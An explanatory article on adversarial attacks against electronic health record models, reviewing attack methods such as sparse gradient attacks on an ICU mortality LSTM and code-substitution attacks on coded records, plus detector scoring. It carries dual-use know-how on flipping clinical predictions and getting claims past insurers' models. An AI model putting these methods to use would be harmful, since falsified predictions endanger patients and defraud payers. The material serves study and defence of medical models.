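# Adversarial attacks on electronic health record models, and why they are hard to detect

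## Patient records as model input, and what it means to attack them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, treatments, measurements and notes. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States with a basic digital system rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 75.5% in 2014. Researchers train neural networks on these records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, develop a disease or return after discharge.

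Electronic health record models share a weakness with neural networks for images and speech. An attacker can flip the output by changing a few well-chosen input values, even when the model is accurate on ordinary data. The deliberately changed input is called an adversarial example, and the change itself is the perturbation. A detector flags inputs that have probably been tampered with. Most detectors come from work on images, whereas a patient's record is longitudinal, a sequence over hours or visits.

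### The two forms of a record

Hospital databases store time-stamped events, but a neural network needs numbers in a regular arrangement. Much of the research on attacks starts from the events in MIMIC-III, a database from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 38,597 adults and 53,423 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012, and 11.5% of the adults' hospital admissions ended in death. Johnson and colleagues count a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission. Researchers can obtain the data after completing a course on protecting human participants and signing a data use agreement, which helps explain its popularity. Because the data come from one hospital, a result on MIMIC-III may not hold for another hospital's patients or charting habits. *M3*, a paper on querying clinical databases, reports that a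 successor, MIMIC-IV, covered about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive-care stays as of version 3.0.

One way to arrange the events is in a grid of measurements by hour. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, published code that builds such grids from MIMIC-III. To predict death in hospital, they use 17 physiological variables from the first 48 hours of a stay. If a nurse recorded a variable twice in one interval, the code keeps the later value. If nobody recorded it, the code repeats the previous value, or inserts a preset "normal" value if there is none. Filling in unmeasured values this way is called imputation. A second series, the mask, uses ones and zeros to mark which values were measured. The code also standardises each numeric variable, so that one unit means one standard deviation.

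Here is an invented patient before standardisation, with imputed values in parentheses:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 88 | 92 | 97 | 104 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 121 | 118 | (118) | 109 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | (100) | 162 | (162) | (162) |
| Mask for glucose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The full grid has 76 numbers for each hour, because each categorical variable takes up several columns of zeros and ones and each variable has its mask. Over 48 hours, the input therefore has 3,648 dimensions.

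Imputation also makes a small change harder to define. If someone falsifies the glucose reading in hour 2, the false value spreads to hours 3 and 4, so one edit to the hospital's record becomes three edits to the grid. An attack computed directly on the grid might alter only the glucose value in hour 3. No single entry in the chart could produce that input, because the mask marks hour 3 as unmeasured. An experiment that perturbs the grid therefore may not match anything a person could do to a chart.

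The other arrangement is a sequence of visits, each of which holds a set of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. Each visit becomes a row of zeros and ones with one position for every code in the vocabulary. An invented patient with three visits and a vocabulary of five codes looks like this:

| | Hypertension | Type 2 diabetes | Metformin | Echocardiogram | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
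| Visit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Real vocabularies are far larger. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used records from Sutter Health, an American health system, with the codes grouped into 615 categories. The 263,683 patients averaged 54.48 visits each, with 3.03 codes per visit. A patient with 54 visits has a table of 33,210 positions, about 164 of which contain a one. Data in which most entries are zero or were never measured is called sparse.

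### Two models that recur in the experiments

For hourly grids the common choice is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It processes one time step after another and passes a vector of numbers, the cell state, from each step to the next. In condensed notation, the update that Harutyunyan and colleagues use is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \sigma_h(c_t).$$

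Here $c_t$ is the cell state after hour $t$, $h_t$ is the output of the step, $\sigma_h$ is a fixed function applied to each entry, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. From the measurements for hour $t$ and the previous output $h_{t-1}$, the network computes the new information $u_t$, with entries between −1 and 1, and the three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, with entries between 0 and 1. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, $i_t$ how much new information is added, and $o_t$ how much of the result is output. An altered value in hour 5 can therefore influence a prediction at hour 48, if the gates preserve its effect that long. The MIMIC-III benchmark task is to identify which of 21,139 stays ended in death, as 13.23% did. LSTMs scored higher than logistic regression on this task, though the difference was not statistically significant for three of the six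 LSTM variants.

For visits with codes, several experiments use RETAIN, the model that Choi and colleagues introduced for predicting heart failure. It first turns each visit $x_j$ into a shorter vector $v_j$. Two recurrent networks then run through the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces a single weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, and these weights sum to one. The other produces a vector of weights $\beta_j$ for the components of the visit. The model adds everything up,

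$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j \, \beta_j \odot v_j,$$

and computes its prediction from $c$. Weights of this sort are known as attention. Because the last steps are simple, one can calculate how much each code at each visit contributed to the prediction, given the attention weights.

Choi and colleagues chose the reverse order to imitate a doctor who looks at recent visits first, and they also argue that it makes the computation more stable. The reverse order may matter less than the model's name suggests (RETAIN stands for "reverse time attention"). *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020) adapted the model to forecast glucose in people with diabetes and dropped the time reversal because it had no apparent benefit.

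### How large is a small change?

Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *RADAR*, give the usual formal definition. Let $F$ be the model and $x$ the original record. A changed record $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example if $F(x_{adv}) \neq F(x)$ and the distance between the two records stays below some limit $C$. Everything then depends on how one measures distance. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, with one number for each entry of the record, the three common measures are

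$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L1 norm is the total amount of change, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. They can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders:

| Perturbation | Entries changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
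|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standardised value moves by 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One hundred standardised values move by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Four codes switch between 0 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Changing one value by 3 standard deviations is a smaller attack than changing a hundred values by 0.1 each under the L1 norm, but a larger one under the L2 and L-infinity norms. If heart rates have a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute, the large change is 54 beats, which a nurse would probably question, while each small change is less than 2 beats, which nobody would question. The L-infinity norm is useless for codes because it equals 1 whether the attacker flips one code or a thousand.

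A perturbation is sparse if it changes few entries and dense if it changes many, regardless of how sparse the data is. Attacks on images are mostly dense, since a faint shift in every pixel is invisible. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* that this strategy makes little sense for health data. A dense perturbation could add both hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who never had either, and the record would then describe a new illness instead of differing slightly from the original. They therefore penalise the L1 norm of the perturbation, which pushes most of its entries to exactly zero. They acknowledge that a sparse attack usually needs larger changes to the entries it does alter.

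### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the output would change if each input value changed slightly. The attacker then uses the gradient to adjust the record step by step. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can train a substitute model and build adversarial examples against it that may also fool the real one.

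*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) compared white-box and black-box attacks on models for eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions. The models classified between 87.6% and 94.9% of unaltered images correctly. White-box attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.02 reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. Black-box attacks under the same limit reduced it to 0.01% on eye photographs, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin lesions. The substitute models used for the black-box attacks had the same architecture as their targets. This assumption favors the attacker, but it is fair for medical imaging, where most published systems adapt one of a few standard networks. Models of patient records are less uniform. Wang and colleagues say that most of them use different datasets and preprocessing, so the image results do not establish how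 well an attack would transfer from one record model to another.

An evasion attack changes a record that a trained model is about to process, while a poisoning attack tampers with the data from which the model learns. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the two separately in its taxonomy of attacks. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which altered training data plants a hidden rule, so that the model later misclassifies any record containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Evasion requires less access because the attacker only needs to influence one record before the model processes it. Poisoning requires access to the training data, but a backdoor can affect every later patient whose record contains the trigger.

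### Who would alter a record, and why

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, gives the fullest account of motives, starting with billing. American insurers pay according to the codes that a doctor or hospital submits, and they screen claims with automated fraud detectors that increasingly rely on machine learning. Providers already shape their codes to their advantage, for example by upcoding, which means systematically billing for more expensive services than those they performed.

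Some adjustments involve no false entries. Finlayson and colleagues cite advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a medical association, against billing for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject the combination. The Society recommends using codes for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome instead. In the article's illustration, an insurer denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, unspecified heart disease and obesity, but approves it when hypertension and two blood-fat disorders replace metabolic syndrome. Every code in the approved claim may be accurate. An attack algorithm could automate the search for such combinations.

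Finlayson and colleagues also consider motives other than money. A physician who is certain that a patient needs an opioid might add particular codes or phrases to the record so that an insurer's risk model approves the prescription. A company running a drug trial might add noise to patients' wearable readings after treatment. The 2018 preprint adds that an insurer could alter mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery it must cover. In most of these cases the attacker produces or handles the data as part of their work and needn't break into anything. Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the data when it is captured, so that investigators could spot later changes. This would expose an insurer that edits an image afterwards, but not a doctor who enters a misleading code in the original record.

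As of March 2019, nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care, according to the *Science* article, which cited upcoding as a sign that the incentives existed. Known attacks on longitudinal records, such as those by Sun and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, are experiments on models the researchers had trained themselves. The motives for a real attack concern claims, prescriptions and trial results, but the usual experimental target is a model that predicts death in intensive care, where it is harder to say who would profit from a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues used attacks to find the measurements to which a prediction is most sensitive, so that clinicians could take more care over them.

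### How to score a detector

Researchers measure a detector's performance by its detection rate, the share of attacked records that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of untouched records that it flags. Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each record and flag those above some threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarise this trade-off by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked record scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every attacked record scores higher than every untouched one.

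None of these figures depends on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 records are attacked, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 90 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 untouched records, which gives 4,995 false alarms. Of the 5,085 alarms, fewer than 2% are real, and a hospital would have to examine about 56 flagged records for every attack it finds. The same detector looks quite different when attacks are more frequent:

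| Attacked records per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.5% |

Accuracy, the share of all records that the detector classifies correctly, is highest in the first row, where the smallest share of alarms is real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate there. The attack frequencies here are invented, and the true frequency is unknown. But if attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate has to be very low. For half of the alarms in the first row to be real, it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

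A false-alarm rate of 5% is a realistic starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest setting thresholds so that, for example, 95% of untouched records pass each of their detector's three tests. Because failing any one test triggers an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

Accuracy alone can also hide what kind of errors a detector makes. *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Watson and Al Moubayed) reports 77% accuracy for a detector on MIMIC-III. If half of the test records were attacked, the detector could have caught 59% of the attacked records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, or caught 99% and wrongly flagged 45%. Any detection rate also applies only to the attacks tested. A detector that catches nearly all other attacks may miss an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that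 detector.

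## The 2018 attack on an intensive-care mortality model

Sun and colleagues carried out an early attack on a recurrent model of patient records, an LSTM they trained on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. For each patient the model classified correctly, they looked for a small, sparse perturbation that reversed the prediction. The attack is white-box because it uses the model's gradient and raw output scores.

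### The data and the model

The dataset has 37,559 records, and the patient died in 4,153 (11.1%) of them. Each record contains 19 variables at 48 hourly positions, or 912 dimensions. Six of the variables are vital signs: heart rate, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, temperature, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation. The other 13 are laboratory results, including sodium, lactate, creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and PaCO2 (the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood).

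The researchers first filled each gap with the patient's own average for that variable. They then replaced each outlier with the patient's previous value. An outlier was any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles) below the first quartile or above the third. Next they made every series 48 hours long by cutting the earliest hours from longer series and adding placeholder values to the start of shorter ones, so the last position always holds the most recent data. The median series was only 32 hours long, so at least half of the records begin with 16 or more hours of placeholders. Finally, they rescaled each variable so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1.

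The outlier rule probably removed real information. In *Predictive modeling in urgent care*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2018) used the same kinds of measurements from MIMIC-III and found that creatinine and lactate have long tails of high values. In data like this, the rule mostly deletes high readings, many of which come from the sickest patients.

The network has an LSTM layer of 128 units, a second layer of 32 units and two outputs, one for survival and one for death. Because deaths were rare, the researchers discarded survivors from the training data until the two groups were the same size, but they tested the model on the original proportions. It separated deaths from survivals with an AUC of 0.909. It recognised 81% of the deaths, but only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did so. The F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 0.543. Tang and colleagues, whose team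 shared three members with this one, had obtained an AUC of 0.907 with an LSTM on similar data, so the target was a typical model for its time.

### The attack objective

Suppose that the model assigns a record $X$ to class $y$, and that the attacker wants the other class, $\tilde y$. The attack searches for the changed record $\tilde X$ that minimises

$$\max\left\{ Z(\tilde X)_y - Z(\tilde X)_{\tilde y},\; -\kappa \right\} + \lambda \, \|\tilde X - X\|_1 .$$

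Here $Z$ stands for the model's two raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. The first term is the original class's lead over the other class. Reducing this lead moves the record towards the boundary, and the prediction flips when the lead falls below zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far past the boundary the attack tries to move the record. At the usual setting of 0, moving further past the boundary does not reduce the first term. The second term is the L1 norm of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of change.

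The algorithm alternates between adjusting the record along the gradient and soft thresholding, which moves every changed entry back towards its original value by $\lambda$ and cancels any change smaller than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, proposed changes of 0.01, 0.05 and −0.12 become 0, 0.03 and −0.10. Soft thresholding keeps the perturbation sparse. The formula that Sun and colleagues print for it would cancel every decrease, but their attacks include decreases, so their code presumably used the standard two-sided version.

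A higher $\lambda$ leads to fewer but larger changes, and if it is too high the attack fails because nothing changes at all. The researchers therefore ran the attack with several values for each patient and chose the successful result with the lowest score on

$$D = \sqrt{m^2 + 2p^2},$$

where $m$ is the largest change to any entry and $p$ is the share of entries changed. A perturbation that changes 3% of entries by up to 0.15 scores 0.156. One that changes 6% of entries by up to 0.10 scores 0.131, so it would win despite being less sparse. The numbers of changed entries in the results therefore reflect a compromise, and sparser attacks may exist.

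Sun and colleagues prefer sparse attacks mainly because a dense one could add a new illness to the record, but their example involves diagnoses and their model receives only measurements. For measurements, the equivalent would be a fall in blood pressure together with a rise in lactate and creatinine, which would suggest shock. A dense perturbation would have to be fairly large to produce this pattern, and moving every value by half a percent of its range would not make a new illness appear.

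Their other argument for sparsity applies more directly to measured data. They wanted to find the entries on which a prediction depends, and a dense perturbation is little help because it changes nearly every entry. A sparse perturbation is also more practical for someone who has to edit a chart by hand, because it requires a few dozen false values rather than 912.

### How often the attack succeeded

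Changing about 3% of a patient's entries (about 27 of 912), none by more than 0.15, was enough to flip the prediction to death for more than half of the survivors attacked. For a patient with 32 hours of data, 27 entries is closer to 4.5% of those that hold real or imputed values. Sun and colleagues also report an average perturbation below 0.02, but don't say whether it includes untouched entries. Averaged over all 912 entries, 27 changes of at most 0.15 would come to no more than 0.0045, so the figure seems to cover only the changed entries. If so, most of them moved far less than 0.15.

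These success rates cover only patients whom the model had classified correctly. Its error rates imply that, even without an attack, it misclassified about 14% of survivors and 19% of the patients who died.

Flipping a predicted death to survival was harder than the reverse, and Sun and colleagues do not explain why. The balanced training data may have contributed. When a model is trained on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, its decision boundary falls at a true risk of about 11%, the death rate in the full data. A survivor's record therefore needs less change to cross the boundary than it would if the boundary were at a true risk of 50%.

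### What 0.15 means at the bedside

Sun and colleagues don't give the minimum and maximum they used for scaling, but their outlier rule allows an estimate. The widest range that can survive it is four times the interquartile range. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Intensive Care Unit Patients Using Causal SurvivalNet*, report quartiles at admission for patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor database. Applying the rule to their figures gives these upper limits:

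| Measurement | First to third quartile | Widest range after outlier removal | 0.15 of that range | 0.02 of that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 75–101 | 36–140 | 16 | 2 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.7–1.4 | 0–2.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 105–166 | 14–258 | 37 | 5 |

The conversion is approximate because the patients differ and the quartiles describe only admission values, whereas the original attack used values from the whole series.

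A heart rate that moves from 86 to 102 for an hour would not be surprising in intensive care. A rise in creatinine from 0.9 to 1.27 mg/dL is also believable, but a doctor would probably act on it, because a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is a standard criterion for acute kidney injury. The largest changes are therefore plausible but not negligible. An average change of 0.02 would be too small to notice in any of the three measurements.

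The timing of a change could still look odd. Hospitals measure creatinine perhaps once or twice a day, so most of its 48 hourly values are imputed, and the attack can alter these imputed values one at a time, which no chart entry could do.

### Which hours and measurements changed

Most changes fell in the last hours before the prediction. One reason is the LSTM's forget gate. If it kept 95% of the cell state each hour, about 11% of a change made in hour 5 would remain at hour 48, compared with 86% of a change made in hour 45. The L1 penalty is the same for both, so the optimization favors the later one. Some of the pattern may also come from preprocessing, since the early positions of at least half the records contain only placeholders. A detector might exploit this concentration of changes.

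Sodium, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation were exceptions to this pattern, as they tended to be more susceptible at earlier hours across all patients. In two example patients, a higher sodium value pushed the prediction towards survival between about hours 38 and 44, but towards death at hour 48. The model evidently responded to the shape of the sodium curve as well as its level.

To rank the measurements, Sun and colleagues calculated a susceptibility score for each variable at each hour. They multiplied the largest change that the attack made there in any patient by the share of patients in whom it changed that entry. Adding up the 48 hourly scores gives a total for each variable. The five highest totals in each direction were as follows, with the variation between five test groups in parentheses:

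| Rank | Survival to death | Death to survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium, 0.64 (0.13) | Creatinine, 1.95 (0.46) |
| 2 | PaCO2, 0.61 (0.13) | Sodium, 1.48 (0.21) |
| 3 | Bicarbonate, 0.57 (0.13) | Lactate, 0.72 (0.33) |
| 4 | Glucose, 0.51 (0.12) | Bicarbonate, 0.56 (0.27) |
| 5 | Creatinine, 0.46 (0.15) | pH, 0.54 (0.15) |

The order within the first column means little, because the gaps are smaller than the variation between groups. Some variables rank differently depending on the direction of the flip. Lactate ranks third for flips towards survival but sixteenth for flips towards death, while temperature is near the bottom of both lists.

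One weakness of the score is that it uses the largest change in any patient, so one extreme case can raise it considerably. A large change may indicate that the model was hard to fool, since patients far from the decision boundary need larger perturbations, as Sun and colleagues point out. A high score can therefore mean either that the attack changed an entry often or that it had to change it a lot in one patient.

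### A tool for clinicians

Sun and colleagues suggested that the scores could direct clinicians to the most sensitive measurements and help hospitals decide how often to repeat expensive laboratory tests. They did not try either use with clinicians.

The attack is an imperfect guide to which values need checking, because real measurement errors don't target the model's weak points. A typical successful attack changes a few dozen entries in a coordinated way, so a high score for creatinine doesn't show that one faulty creatinine test would flip the prediction. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary error, which adds random noise to creatinine alone and measures how much a model's treatment recommendations change. The test counts a large change as a fault, on the grounds that these recommendations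 should depend mainly on the patient's circulation.

Rankings of important measurements also depend on the method used. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares several methods by altering the entries each one ranks highest and measuring the effect on the predicted risk. For one mortality model trained on MIMIC-III, altering the top 10% of entries gave scores between 0.015 and 0.082, depending on the method. Sun and colleagues did not compare their ranking with any other.

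A model that is too sensitive to small changes in its input can also respond too little to large ones. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) took the records of healthy-looking survivors and moved vital signs into dangerous ranges. Their LSTM, also trained on MIMIC-III, detected only 37.8% of the cases in which a single measurement became critical. Its predicted risk barely changed with glucose, which ranks fourth in the left-hand column above. The two LSTMs had different inputs and training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show why a ranking of measurements by susceptibility can't replace a ranking by medical importance. Pias and colleagues warn that training a model to resist small perturbations could make it even less responsive to a patient who is deteriorating.

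No one appears to have published an independent replication or refutation of the 2018 attack. *SurvAttack* (2024) cites the attack but targets survival models, which predict the time until an event. The mortality model in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) takes a single row of 153 values instead of a time series.

Sun and colleagues tested no detector; Wang and colleagues later evaluated RADAR on the same database. One possible check would use the chemistry of the blood, because three of the 19 variables are tied together by the equation

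$$\text{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{\text{bicarbonate}}{0.03 \times \text{PaCO2}} .$$

With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and PaCO2 at 40 mmHg, pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises PaCO2 to 46 mmHg and leaves bicarbonate unchanged, pH should fall to 7.34, so a record that still shows 7.40 is inconsistent. The attack objective does not enforce this relation, but the preprocessing doesn't either, because it fills gaps in each variable separately. A detector that checked for this inconsistency would therefore also flag many unaltered records.

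## Attacks on records made of diagnosis and treatment codes

The attack by Sun and colleagues relies on being able to change measurements by a few percent of their range. A diagnosis code is either in the record or absent, so the smallest possible perturbation adds, removes or replaces one whole code. Researchers therefore usually limit the number of codes an attack can change, for example to five per patient.

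Even a low limit on the number of codes an attacker can change leaves too many combinations to try them all. If a patient has 85 codes and each has ten possible substitutes, there are 850 ways to replace one code but about 3.3 trillion ways to replace five. The main attacks on coded records differ in how they narrow this search.

The number of changed codes is also a poor measure of how odd the altered record looks. Swapping one sedative for another and adding a heart attack diagnosis each count as one change. An altered record is usually called *plausible* if a domain expert would find it realistic and coherent. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, points out that limiting the norm of the change can keep an altered image plausible but does not reliably do so for tables.

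Two codes can be next to each other in a classification even though almost no patient has both. *SurvAttack* gives the example of 250.00 and 250.01, the codes for type 2 and type 1 diabetes in the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). A change can also conflict with the rest of the patient's history. If someone deletes a diabetes diagnosis but leaves the metformin, the record contains a treatment without a reason. Genuine records have gaps like this too, because doctors don't code everything, so the mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering.

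### Using the model's gradient and attention

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAVA, an attack that chooses its changes using a saliency map and attention weights, both taken from inside the model. The saliency map uses the gradient to estimate how strongly the prediction responds to each code at each visit. The attention weights, like those in RETAIN, measure how much each visit counts towards the prediction. LAVA favours codes that the prediction is sensitive to and that belong to visits with high weights, and it aims to make as few changes as possible.

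The gradient is a rougher guide for codes than for measurements. It gives the slope of the output at the current record, but removing a code is always a full step from 1 to 0. If the slope is 0.4, the straight-line estimate is that removing the code will lower the predicted risk by 0.4. The real drop might be 0.05 or 0.6, because a neural network's output doesn't follow a straight line.

In tests on attention-based models, LAVA reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) from 0.5 to 0.08. Precision is the share of patients flagged by the model who have the outcome it predicts, and recall is the share of patients with that outcome whom the model flags. The AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Ranking patients at random gives an AUPR roughly equal to the share who have the outcome, so 0.08 is slightly worse than chance if 10% of patients have it, but well above chance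 if 2% do.

An and colleagues also say that LAVA automatically minimises the likelihood of detection. Their abstract gives no results from clinicians or a detector to support this, but Watson and Al Moubayed later tested a detector against the attack.

### Using only the model's output

A company that sells risk predictions may keep its model private, so an attacker can't see its gradients or attention weights. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) developed *MedAttacker*, which they believed was the first black-box attack on health risk models. It needs only the risk score the model returns for a submitted record.

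MedAttacker first chooses a position in the history and then a substitute code. To find promising visits, it feeds the model longer and longer parts of the history and records how much each visit changes the score:

$$\xi_t = F(v_1,\dots,v_t) - F(v_1,\dots,v_{t-1}).$$

Here $F$ is the model's risk score and $v_t$ is visit $t$. If the score is 0.30 after three visits and 0.55 after four, the fourth visit contributes 0.25. MedAttacker measures each code's importance similarly, by deleting the code and recomputing the score. This gives the actual effect of removing the code, which a gradient only estimates.

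These measurements set the initial probability of choosing each position. Reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward, then raises the probability of choosing positions where substitutions change the score most. At each chosen position, MedAttacker tries up to ten codes from the same diagnostic category and keeps the most effective one.

The attack takes many queries. For a record with 20 visits of about four codes each, the initial measurements alone require roughly 100. A company might detect the attack by watching for a burst of nearly identical records from one user, even if each record looked normal. Ye and colleagues did not test this defense.

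The data came from insurance claims, with separate datasets for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. Each had between 9,540 and 12,320 cases, a quarter positive. Patients averaged about 40 visits, with four or five diagnosis codes per visit. The target models were RETAIN, SAnD and HiTANet. SAnD is a transformer, which processes all visits in parallel instead of one after another, and HiTANet also uses information about time.

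In the main test, MedAttacker could replace up to five codes and had access to at most 20 visits. Five codes are about 3% of the average heart failure patient's history. The success rate is the share of all test patients whose prediction changed from right to wrong, so it equals the number of percentage points by which the model's accuracy fell:

| Dataset and method | HiTANet | RETAIN | SAnD |
|---|---|---|---|
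| Heart failure, MedAttacker | 23.05% | 8.98% | 3.46% |
| Heart failure, random substitutions | 1.62% | 0.97% | 0.38% |
| Kidney disease, MedAttacker | 21.89% | 8.84% | 12.93% |
| Kidney disease, random substitutions | 1.25% | 0.59% | 1.90% |
| Dementia, MedAttacker | 26.83% | 14.68% | 4.40% |
| Dementia, random substitutions | 1.68% | 1.26% | 0.70% |

Random substitutions never changed more than 2% of predictions, so the choice of codes matters. The benefit of using the order of visits is much less clear. Ye and colleagues also adapted PWWS, an attack on text, by treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. The adapted PWWS beat MedAttacker in three of the nine comparisons. Averaged over the target models, MedAttacker's lead over PWWS was 1.3 percentage points for heart failure, 0.2 for kidney disease and 0.4 for dementia.

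Tests that removed parts of MedAttacker support the same conclusion. Against HiTANet on the heart failure data, the success rate fell from 23.05% to 18.02% when the attack chose substitutes at random, but only to 22.19% when it started without the visit and code scores. The choice of substitute therefore mattered more than starting from those scores.

Raising the limit from five changes to 15 increased the attack's success rate to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at five but letting the attacker choose from 40 visits instead of 20 increased it slightly more, to 31.33%. A longer record gives an attacker more places to look for a weak point, so a limit on the number of changes protects patients with long histories less.

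Ye and colleagues also ran LAVA against RETAIN on the same data. LAVA, which had access to the model's internals, did better on heart failure (12.34% against 8.98%) and kidney disease (10.85% against 8.84%). MedAttacker did better on dementia (14.68% against 11.39%). Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the dementia dataset was too small to train a model with accurate gradients. MedAttacker may also have done better because it measures the effect of changing a whole code, which a gradient only approximates. Ye and colleagues did not test either explanation.

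They also recommend transformers as a defence, but the results don't show that transformers are safer in general. The recommendation is based on SAnD, a transformer that resisted the attack better than RETAIN on heart failure and dementia. But SAnD was easier to fool than RETAIN on kidney disease, and HiTANet, which also contains a transformer, was the most vulnerable model on all three datasets.

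One example shows what a successful attack looks like. HiTANet gave a patient with heart failure a risk score of 0.70, and three substitutions reduced it to 0.33:

| Original code | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Alcohol abuse | Alcohol dependence in remission |
| Low back pain | Neck disorder |
| Chronic airway obstruction | Other chronic bronchitis |

Ye and colleagues argue that the altered record still looks reasonable because each substitute comes from the same category as the original. The third substitution supports this argument because the two diagnoses overlap heavily. The first is more doubtful because the patient's next visit still lists alcohol abuse, which a reader might take for a relapse or a coding error. Ye and colleagues did not test a detector or ask clinicians to judge the altered records.

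### Keeping substitutes clinically close

A shared category does not rule out contradictions such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes in the same patient. *SurvAttack*, by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, therefore restricts its changes further. It uses medical ontologies, which group related codes into hierarchies. These are ICD-9 for diagnoses and the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification for drugs. A new code must share a parent with an existing code and appear alongside that code often enough in real records. In the experiments, the threshold was a conditional probability of 0.75.

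A third restriction applies to the record as a whole. A neural network converts the original and altered records into vectors $E$ and $E^*$, and the attack compares them by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(E, E^*) = \frac{E \cdot E^*}{\|E\| \, \|E^*\|},$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity must stay at or above 0.90. Within these limits, the attack can add, remove or replace codes. It ranks the possible changes by their effect on the prediction and by how little they reduce the similarity, then works down the list.

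These rules still allow medically significant changes. In one example, the attack made 11 changes to the record of a patient with 44 codes, and the similarity was still 0.96. One change replaced a barbiturate with a benzodiazepine. Both are sedatives, but a pharmacist would not treat them as interchangeable. Across the four target models, the diagnosis added most often was a heart attack, in 12.4% of attacks. The hierarchy permits this addition because ICD-9 places heart attacks beside other forms of heart disease caused by poor blood supply, but most doctors would consider it a major change.

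Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues computed the similarity score with a network they had pretrained to predict survival, so the score may not reflect differences that matter to a clinician but not to that task. They did not check the 0.90 limit against clinicians' judgements, and they did not test any detectors.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked survival models that predicted the time until acute kidney injury. The data covered 77,809 patients of a university medical center between 2009 and 2021, who averaged 66 diagnosis and drug codes over five visits. About 84% of the patients were censored, meaning no kidney injury appeared during the period on record. The researchers attacked the records of 3,549 patients, 565 of whom had an observed injury.

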